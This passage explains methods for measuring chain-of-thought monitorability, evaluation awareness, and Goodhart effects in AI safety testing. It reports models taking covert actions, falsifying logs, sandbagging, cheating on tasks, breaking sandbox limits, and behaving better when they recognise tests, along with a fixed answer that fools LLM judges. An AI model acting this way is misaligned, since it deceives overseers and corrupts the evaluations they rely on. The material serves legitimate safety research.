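with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 cut to 1. The upper limit is Guan and colleagues' adjusted sensitivity, so their score describes the most favourable case. Putting the lower limit of 0.25 into the worked example would reduce the overall score from 0.69 to 0.23. More runs wouldn't narrow the range, because the missing information is which answers the hint caused. According to Fu and colleagues, a research note by Guan and others of 20 October 2026 derives equivalent limits.

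The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to explain how a hint affected them, and most scores improved under both limits. But for one small model on logic puzzles, the score rose by 12.45 points with the upper limit and fell by 6.22 with the lower one. The data therefore don't show whether the training made that model's reasoning on those puzzles easier or harder to monitor.

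Using questions where the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint can narrow the range. If the hinted answer appears in 60% of runs with the hint but only 2% without, and the monitor again flags half, the limits are 0.48 and 0.52. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### Models that rely on hints to different degrees

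The adjustment is meant to make models comparable even if one follows hints more often than another, but it does so only when the monitor's flags are accurate. Suppose a monitor catches half of the hint-caused answers from each of two models and wrongly flags a fifth of the hinted answers that the model would have given anyway. Both models give the hinted answer in 20% of runs without the hint. With the hint, the first model gives it in 60% of runs and the second in 30%. If the hint accounts for exactly the minimum share in each case, the scores are as follows.

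| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hinted answers due to the hint | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of hinted answers the monitor flags | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The monitor works equally well on both models, but the one that relies less on the hint scores as much more monitorable. Most of that model's answers to hinted questions don't depend on the hint, yet the formula counts flagging some of them as a success for the monitor.

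Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) met a strong form of this problem in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, which compares models that reason in words with models that reason in internal numerical states. On mathematics problems, a hint giving the correct answer raised the accuracy of a model without reasoning steps from 25.5% to 47.5%, but lowered the accuracy of one of the models that reason internally from 55.5% to 30.7%. Comparing how well monitors detect reliance on the hint would have meant little because one of the models hardly relied on it.

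Ferreira and colleagues trained all the models further to use hints and saved versions that relied on them to many different degrees. This let them compare monitors on models that relied on hints equally. They found that the task and the monitor's access to a model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. A limitation is that the results describe models trained to exploit hints, all built on a base model with only a billion parameters. They also label each run by whether the hint changed the model's single most likely answer, which gives them a known target for every item but leaves out the variation that Guan and colleagues measure.

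### Effects that are only noise

When a hint or other change to the prompt has no effect, the adjusted score can penalize a monitor for being correct. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer about 30% of the time with or without the change. In 30 runs of each kind, it might by chance give that answer 11 times with the change and eight times without. The formula then attributes at least three of the 11 answers to the change and scores the monitor on whether it flags that many, so a monitor that correctly flags none gets 0.

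This happened in OpenAI's own results on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In the test, the model is told that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced dangerous knowledge, and a monitor tries to spot deliberate mistakes. During one large training run, the monitorability score on this test fell sharply. The 2025 paper already noted that the prompt's effect had shrunk almost to zero at the same time. Guan and colleagues later confirmed that the drop was an artefact. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the score depended on the monitor finding a reason for ordinary mistakes.

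OpenAI's fix splits the 30 runs of each kind. It uses 18 to decide whether the prompt had a real effect, requiring an estimated effect of more than 1.96 standard errors, and computes the score from the other 12. Using the same runs for both steps would select questions where chance had exaggerated the effect. Under the new rule, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging questions qualified from about step 600 of training onwards, so OpenAI would no longer report a score for that stage.

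Each model keeps only the questions on which it responds to the hint, so two models may end up with different questions, a problem that also came up with missing beliefs in MASK. Comparisons can also lose whole tests. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared two Google models and left out five sets of hint questions because at least one model didn't respond to the hints enough. It also dropped a test of misbehaviour because one model never misbehaved. Its finding that the models were similarly monitorable therefore applies only to the remaining tests.

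### The monitor's own ability

A monitorability score depends on both the model that writes the reasoning and the monitor that reads it. Guan and colleagues point out that perfectly faithful reasoning in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't process French. They also found that letting a weak monitor reason for longer raised the scores of the strong model it was reading, although the strong model's reasoning hadn't changed.

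A developer who upgrades the monitor between two model releases can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the new model or the new monitor. But an old monitor may be worse at following how newer models reason. The safest design is to run both monitors on both models. If both monitors rank the models in the same order, the monitor's ability is unlikely to explain the difference between the models' scores.

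The monitor's developer may also affect the scores. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, and OpenAI models tended to score highest. They acknowledge that shared habits of expression might have raised those scores. Repeating the evaluation with another developer's monitor would test this.

It also helps to know what a monitor can work out without the reasoning. Guan and colleagues ran monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers, and these did much worse overall than monitors that saw the reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception to the general ranking. Its written reasoning was the least monitorable of the models compared, but its actions and answers alone were relatively informative. A developer who monitors actions and answers as well as reasoning could therefore reach a different conclusion about that model from one who looks only at the reasoning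 score.

### Length of the reasoning

Longer reasoning was generally more monitorable in Guan and colleagues' tests, both when a single model thought for longer and over the course of training. A model can therefore become less monitorable by becoming more concise. Whether to adjust for length depends on the question, as it did for refusals and answer length. The raw score is right for a company that wants to know how well it can oversee a model as deployed, because short reasoning is a weakness in that setting. Researchers who want to know whether a new design makes reasoning harder to monitor for reasons other than its length should compare models at similar lengths.

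Engels and colleagues wanted the second kind of comparison, but they could not control for the length of the reasoning because neither DiffusionGemma nor the ordinary Gemma 4 model lets developers set it. DiffusionGemma, which drafts and revises many words at once, wrote shorter reasoning on every test. They argue that this would tend to lower its scores, so the difference in length probably doesn't explain why the new design did as well as the old one, though it could be hiding an advantage.

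Even a comparison at equal length may be unfair if one model normally needs more words than the other. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to train three small models to reason more briefly. The models acknowledged what had influenced them about as often as before, even when their reasoning was much shorter. Monitorability fell in some cases of very heavy compression. In those cases, how much a model's reasoning had shrunk from its original length predicted the loss better than the number of words left did. One model could write more than another and still be much less monitorable.

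The same experiment shows how a faithfulness score can pick up a different feature. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave another model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the answer to a related question. They measured how much the written reasoning helped:

gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 75% with it, the gain is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%. But a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If this limits even a perfect predictor to 80% accuracy, the gain can't exceed 0.20/0.40, or 50%, however faithful the reasoning is.

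In 11 of 15 cases, the training significantly lowered this gain. The change correlated more strongly with the consistency of the model's answers (0.87) than with the length of its reasoning (0.46). Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from unpredictable answers rather than from information missing from the text.

The most striking case suggests that consistency isn't entirely a nuisance. One model originally diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning mentioned this. After training, its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and its gain from 76.7% to 11.8%. The reasoning still presented a moderately raised glucose level as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer reliably followed it. A reader who believed that explanation would be misled, and a faithfulness score should reflect that.

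### What else changed in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that monitorability decreased substantially compared with earlier models and was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, for most output lengths.

The comparison by length makes it unlikely that Astra scored lower only because it wrote less, but it doesn't rule out every effect of length. The two models may need different settings or harder questions to produce the same number of words, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning of the same length can be compressed to different degrees.

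Astra also became much better at solving problems without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis, estimates that its time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. This estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone.

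Adjusting this difference away would be a mistake when deciding how far to trust a monitor. If a model no longer needs to write down the steps of a task, a monitor has less to read, which is a real loss of oversight. The adjustment makes sense only for finding out whether anything besides ability lowered the score. One way to do that could be to compare the two models on tasks that neither can do without written reasoning.

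OpenAI says that its findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which it instructs the model to evade monitoring. These tests measure what a model can do when told to, so a model may score as less monitorable because it follows instructions more reliably. The results are a good reason to worry about a model that has a motive to hide something, but they are much weaker evidence of how often Astra's ordinary reasoning would omit what a monitor needs to know.

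Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, according to OpenAI. This improvement can lower a monitorability score in tests where the model chooses whether to misbehave. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 runs, blatantly in 60 and subtly in 40. The monitor catches 95% of the blatant cases and half of the subtle ones, or 77% overall. If a newer model misbehaves only in the 40 subtle cases, the monitor's catch rate falls to 50%, even though it is just as good at catching subtle misbehaviour.

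Sensitivity has dropped from 77% to 50%, although the monitor detects each kind of case just as well as before and the number of cases it misses has fallen slightly, from 23 to 20. OpenAI's adversarial tests are less prone to this problem because the instruction specifies the behaviour. For the other tests, a developer can check for it by reporting missed cases per thousand runs alongside the share caught, and by comparing the models on the same kinds of misbehaviour.

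## Separating better behaviour from better recognition of tests

Astra's lower rate of violations could mean that it behaves better, or that it recognises more tests and is careful in those. Training can cause both changes at once. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also that it remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

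In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it recognises and 25% of the tests it doesn't. It recognises a fifth of all the tests, so its overall misbehaviour rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%. Two kinds of training could reduce that rate to 9%.

| | Tests recognised | Misbehaves if it recognises the test | Misbehaves if it doesn't | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 25% | 21% |
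| Training that improves behaviour | 20% | 5% | 10% | 9% |
| Training that improves recognition | 80% | 5% | 25% | 9% |

In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the better-behaved model misbehaves 10% of the time, while the more suspicious one misbehaves 25% of the time, the same rate as before training.

Scoring only the tests that a model doesn't recognise could bias the results, because models probably recognise crude tests more easily, and crude tests may tempt them more or less than subtle ones. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers therefore try to change the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the test the same.

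### The Apollo Research and OpenAI experiment

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran such an experiment with OpenAI in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against deception before it acted. They then counted *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

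One test gives the model an impossible programming task and checks whether it falsely claims success. Another has it record measurements that exceed a permitted limit and checks whether it falsifies the log. Training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training.

After training, the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers altered the models' written reasoning so that it referred to a test more often or less often. The models took fewer covert actions when the references were more frequent, and more when they were less frequent. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the drop from 13% to 0.4%.

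This is good evidence that awareness affected o3, but it doesn't show how much of the drop awareness explains. To measure that, researchers would need to know how the trained model behaves when it has no suspicion, written or unwritten, that it is being tested. The effect may also be smaller in other models. When researchers inserted or removed similar remarks in the reasoning of eight open-weight models, behaviour changed only slightly.

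### Awareness without safety training

A model's awareness of being tested can rise even when nobody is training it to behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, examined an earlier part of o3's training that aimed only at capability, came before any safety training, and was separate from the anti-scheming experiment. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

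When asked afterwards, the model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests over the same period. It may just have become more inclined to think about tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change either, because thoughts about tests also became more common in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the wider term *metagaming* for any reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. They compared how often it occurred at the end of capability training with how often it occurred in the released o3, after safety training.

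| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on questions | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The log result may show a real improvement on both counts, or the model may only have stopped writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. In the other test, metagaming and misaligned actions rose together, so more thinking about the test doesn't always mean better behaviour. The model in that test is told that a high score will block its deployment, so thinking about the consequences of the test could lead it to cheat.

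### Changing the model's internal representation of a test

Editing the written reasoning doesn't remove any awareness that the model leaves unwritten. Steering, which researchers also used to make models more honest on MASK, changes the model's activations instead. Researchers calculate a steering vector v, the kind of direction that awareness probes use, from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest ordinary use or a test. During a safety test, they add αv to the model's activations, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards treating the prompt as ordinary use, and a negative α towards treating it as a test. In the invented example, steering that removed all recognition of tests would raise the better-behaved model's rate from 9% to 10% and the more suspicious model's from 9% to 25%.

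Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, tested steering on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. It learned to add type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a piece of code expects, to its Python code in tests but not in ordinary use. It also learned that a particular cue always means a test. When steered, the model wrote code as it would in ordinary use even when the cue was present.

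The vector came from the model before this training, so it couldn't simply have encoded type hints. The experiment shows that the method can work when test awareness has a known effect. Nobody knows in advance what effect that awareness has in a commercial model, or whether the same vector captures it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the same 16 pairs of prompts on newer open-weight models. In all six models, the vector separated benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the models' responses rarely mentioned a test. An LLM judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's responses a score of 0 on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test).

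Steering towards "test" raised the average score in three of the four models steered, by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The effect was irregular in the fourth, Qwen3-32B. Steering the other way didn't consistently lower the scores, which were already close to zero. The vector can therefore affect what a model says about tests, but Heidari and colleagues didn't measure whether steering made the models misbehave.

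### Steering results in system cards

Anthropic has measured this in several of its own models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic identified features in the model that had grown much stronger during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed some of these features, the model talked less about tests and misbehaved more. In one evaluation, its misalignment rate rose from 0% to 8%.

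The effects on later models appear smaller. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other evaluations. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and leaving out important information than in previous models, but still called it modest.

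A small effect is reassuring only if the steering removed most of the awareness. In Opus 4.6, steering reduced the model's remarks about tests but had little effect on unspoken awareness. If a model recognises 80% of tests before steering and 70% afterwards, the measured effect will be small even if awareness strongly affects its behaviour. In the invented example, the more suspicious model's rate would rise only from 9% to 11%, whereas suppressing awareness completely would raise it to 25%.

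### Whether steering changes only awareness

Misbehaviour could also rise because steering damages the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering sometimes made Qwen3-32B return empty answers. Milder damage might leave the answers fluent but make the model worse at following its safety training.

A *random-direction control* tests for this. The researcher draws every coordinate of a vector from a normal distribution, scales the vector to the same length as v, and adds it at the same layer with the same strength. In a model with 4,096 activation coordinates, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity with v of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so adding it has little effect on awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 9% of tests normally, 16% with the awareness vector and 14% on average with random vectors. Then only two of the seven extra percentage points need an explanation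 specific to awareness. The researcher should use many random vectors, because a single one may have an unusual effect.

Heidari and colleagues compared their vector for detecting awareness with random directions, and confirmed that its ability to separate tests from chats was specific to that direction. But when they compared the vector's readings with the judge's scores prompt by prompt, the highest correlation in any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated more strongly with the scores. These checks concern reading a model's activations, so an experiment that changes the activations needs its own random controls, with misbehaviour as the outcome.

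A vector for almost any meaningful concept might affect behaviour more than random vectors do, because most random directions don't correspond to anything the model uses. A stricter control uses vectors built from pairs of sentences about something unrelated to tests. The UK AI Security Institute included many control vectors when it repeated the Opus 4.6 steering, according to gentic.news.

Related concepts are harder to exclude. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. If awareness and sycophancy share internal directions, suppressing awareness may also weaken sycophancy. Misbehaviour could then rise because the model is less inclined to please anyone.

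Anthropic raised a similar possibility about Opus 4.6. The model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and it may do the same with real users. If so, suppressing that thought removes a defence that works in ordinary use, and the steered result is too pessimistic. Running the steered model on recorded misuse attempts by real users would help check this. If it also complies with those more often than the unsteered model does, the vector has weakened more than the ability to recognise tests.

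Another useful check is to reverse the sign of α, because if v represents awareness, steering in opposite directions should usually have opposite effects. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered o3 with Hua and colleagues' pairs, its behaviour became more aligned on some tests and less aligned on others, and in some cases both directions removed the misaligned actions. They concluded that the distinction between tests and ordinary use was not the right concept for this model.

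### What the model thinks the test measures

The results may be mixed partly because awareness changes behaviour in whatever direction the model predicts will earn a good score. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divided Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested by whether they described the user as testing the model's ability to follow instructions or testing its limits. On a set of safety prompts, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with the instruction-following interpretation, whatever steering the researchers applied. Reducing overall awareness could therefore make the model look safer or less safe, depending on which interpretation became rarer.

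Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six unexpectedly did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. The models said they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

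The models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of the runs in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. But the link between guessing correctly and succeeding is still a correlation, since a model may guess correctly more often on tests that are easier to pass. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that the tests were only approximately matched to real cases.

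### Announcing the test

Outside researchers can rarely steer a commercial model, but they can tell it that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post by peralice (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to the start of a task that offers an easy way to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

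Without the added line, Fable 5.2 still cheated less than its predecessor, so the line doesn't account for the whole improvement. But the model may have suspected a test even without being told. The result is also tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work. Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task, which had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 does.

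### Counting how often a model suspects a test

Many system cards report how often a model suspects it is being tested but don't measure how this suspicion affects its behaviour. The table combines two sets of results from Anthropic. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the sandbox figures, which come from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by breaking out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes the awareness figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. These figures come from separate behavioural audits and give the share of transcripts in which an investigator with access to the model's internals found that awareness of a test had influenced a choice.

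| Model | Used files or credentials outside the sandbox | Awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Test awareness would have to be very common to explain the drop in the breakout rate from 21% to 3.1% on its own. If recognising a test never makes Mythos 5.1 more likely to break out, its rate in unrecognised tests is at least 21%. If Mythos 5.2 were no better in such tests, it could reach 3.1% only by recognising at least 85% of the scenarios (1 − 3.1/21) and breaking out in almost none of those. That is about twice the 43% from the audits. Opus 5.5 also broke out far less often than Mythos 5.1, although their awareness scores were almost the same.

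Real improvement therefore seems likely, but the sandbox scenarios may be easier to recognise as tests than the audits are. To settle this, Anthropic would have to measure awareness of being tested in the sandbox scenarios. cheema's main criticism is that the system card barely estimates how much, and in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI built a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. In about half of the runs, Astra considered in its reasoning how it would be graded. It also stayed within its scope in the other half, so awareness of grading that it wrote down can't explain the whole result, though unwritten awareness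 could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Counting remarks can also miss awareness that a model does write down. During o3's capability training, it increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to output a special marker when it thinks it is being tested, but not to mention this in any other way. Researchers can use the marker to check whether their detectors find unwritten awareness. Activation oracles, one kind of detector, showed little or no ability to do so. But a model trained to produce a marker may not represent awareness in the same way as one that became aware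 without such training.

### More realistic tests and samples of real use

A test that a model can't recognise would avoid the problem, but a setting that seemed real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, according to OpenAI, as reported by Infobae. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario is. Adding convincing names and documents may therefore do little to reduce awareness if nobody would ask an AI system to do the task.

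Developers can get plausible tasks from real failures. In its work on models that run for long periods, OpenAI turned observed incidents into tests and found that improving on them led to safer behaviour in production, which is stronger evidence of better behaviour than a higher test score alone. But repeated training against such tests can make a model overfit to those particular incidents, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say OpenAI has become significantly more cautious about this.

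Samples of real use measure most directly what a developer wants to know, but they often miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a review of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. Users' requests also change over time, so an apparent improvement may only reflect a different mix of requests. A model may also have learned that its developer monitors ordinary use, in which case good behaviour there would not show how it would behave if it treated a conversation as unmonitored.

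## Testing a metric under pressure to raise the score

Realistic tests and samples of ordinary use help researchers judge an existing model. They provide much less evidence about future models if developers are trying to raise the score.

Suppose again that the score is M = T + N, where T is a target property and N is a nuisance feature. Raising T by one point takes a developer three weeks, and raising N by one point takes one week. In six weeks, the developer can add two points to the score through T or six through N. A developer who cares only about the score will work on N and leave T unchanged. The correlation between T and N among older models does not affect this choice, because those models were built when nobody was trying to raise M.

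This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relation between a metric and a goal.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from random error. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model. Their true refusal rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Testing each version on 400 harmful requests adds a sampling error of about 2 points. The highest score will be around 87%, but that version's true rate will be about 83.5% on average, because the developer has selected partly for luck. This effect occurs with any inexact metric. It is fairly harmless in this example, since the top-scoring version is still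 the best choice and a test on new requests would correct the estimate.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation moves a model into a range that nobody has observed. Among ordinary models, those that refuse more harmful requests may also be better at recognising harm. But a developer who pushes the refusal rate to 100% may get a model that refuses everything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

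Rare, large errors make the problem worse. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that makes an LLM judge give full marks regardless of the rest of its content. If a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance that the ten include such an answer is about 1%. With 5,000 answers, it is over 99%. A validation study of 300 ordinary answers would probably include none. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimisation can be either useless or harmful for the true goal, depending on how common very large errors are.

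*Causal Goodhart* results from changing something that only accompanies the goal or carries its effect to the score. Refusals are short, so a judge that rates short answers as safer may work well on existing models. A developer who limits every answer to 50 words will then raise the score without adding any refusals. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skill. Scores on two tests may both rise, but they will probably correlate less afterwards, because one cause of the correlation has changed. Similarly, two safety benchmarks with convergent validity before training may not have it afterwards.

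*Adversarial Goodhart* involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person using the metric. A regulator who approves any model that scores 90% on a public benchmark gives developers a reason to train on the benchmark's questions. Manheim and Garrabrant call problems created by such incentives cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The model being tested can also be the adversary if it has learned to look for whatever grades it.

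A score that rises without any improvement in safety could have any of these causes. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that identifying a form of Goodhart's law requires evidence of its mechanism, not only the symptom. The cause matters because new test items correct for lucky selection but not for a 50-word limit that raises the score on every item.

### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) express part of this mathematically. They study *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are the text it writes. A developer trains a policy on a proxy reward because the true reward, which reflects what the developer wants, isn't available.

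Their definition of *reward hacking* starts from a reference policy, such as the model before the new training. A reward function is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true goal is to reduce commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive much as people do, average speed and commuting time are closely related. But when the cars are trained to maximise average speed, they learn to block the ramps onto the motorway, so traffic already on it moves fast and everyone else waits.

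This definition of reward hacking is narrower than the everyday idea of gaming a metric. It doesn't cover a case where a safety score rises by 20 points and safety stays the same, even though a developer who reports a 20-point safety improvement is wrong.

### How far a correlation can be trusted

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement. Let p be the rise in average proxy reward from the reference policy to the new policy, and g the rise in average true reward. Each is in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

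g ≥ [p − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r.

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy does each thing by how often the reference policy did it, averaging these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1. If the new policy keeps a fifth of the reference behaviour, in the same proportions, and drops the rest, the ratio is 5 for everything it still does, so χ² is 4.

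To prove the bound, let Z be the true reward and Y the proxy reward, both standardised under the reference policy. Under that policy, Y − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can't raise the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². So p − rg is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

The table shows the guaranteed true improvement when the proxy has risen by one standard deviation.

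| Change in behaviour (χ²) | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| 16 | −1.75 | −0.26 |

A negative number doesn't mean that the true reward has fallen, only that the original correlation no longer rules this out. The guarantee reaches zero when

χ² = p² / (1 − r²),

which is about 2.8 for r = 0.8 and 10.3 for r = 0.95. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards that have the given correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is higher than Laidlaw and colleagues' at most points but reaches zero at the same χ². Past that point, there is always some possible goal, with the same correlation to the proxy, on which the new policy does worse than the old one.

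The formula therefore shows when a developer should validate the metric again. The developer would collect trusted ratings of the new model's answers, recalculate r from them and treat the new model as the reference. Developers can't schedule this check after a fixed number of training steps, because the limit depends on how much behaviour has changed for each unit of improvement in the score.

The r in this bound is the correlation across individual answers by one model, so a developer can't substitute a correlation of 0.95 between two benchmarks across 50 models. The bound also requires that the reference policy could have produced anything the new policy does. This condition may technically hold for language models, which give almost any text some tiny probability. But the ratios between the two policies' probabilities can be enormous, and the guarantee may stop being useful early in training.

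Keeping the change in behaviour small doesn't ensure a useful guarantee. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Training with a penalty on √χ² still worked in their experiments. In the traffic simulation, the true reward was −2,280 for the reference policy, −57,380 after training on the proxy alone and −1,150 with the best penalty. For a chatbot, the corresponding figures were 16.37, 9.16 and 16.94. The chatbot's "true" reward came from a larger reward model, and they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

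### A fixed answer at the top of the leaderboards

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far someone could raise the score of a model with no ability. They submitted a "null model" that replies to every instruction with the same irrelevant text. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on three benchmarks of chatbot quality.

| Benchmark | Fixed answer | Best verified model, before October 2024 |
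|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The fixed answer exploited the way the judge processes its evaluation form, so the judge failed to identify which answers it was comparing. The length adjustment inflated the score further because the regression credited the answer for being short. AlpacaEval's rank correlation of 0.98 with human votes did not rule out this failure, since none of the models used to calculate it was designed to confuse the judge.

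Zheng and colleagues tuned the text on a public set of instructions, without using the benchmarks' questions, and it still worked on those questions. Keeping test questions secret therefore doesn't help when the weakness is in the judge. Two simple repairs also failed. Publishing only paraphrases of the judge's form didn't help, because a text tuned on them still won under the original. A filter for improbable text, set loosely enough to accept all of the baseline model's answers, also accepted a version that had won 76.8% of comparisons after length control.

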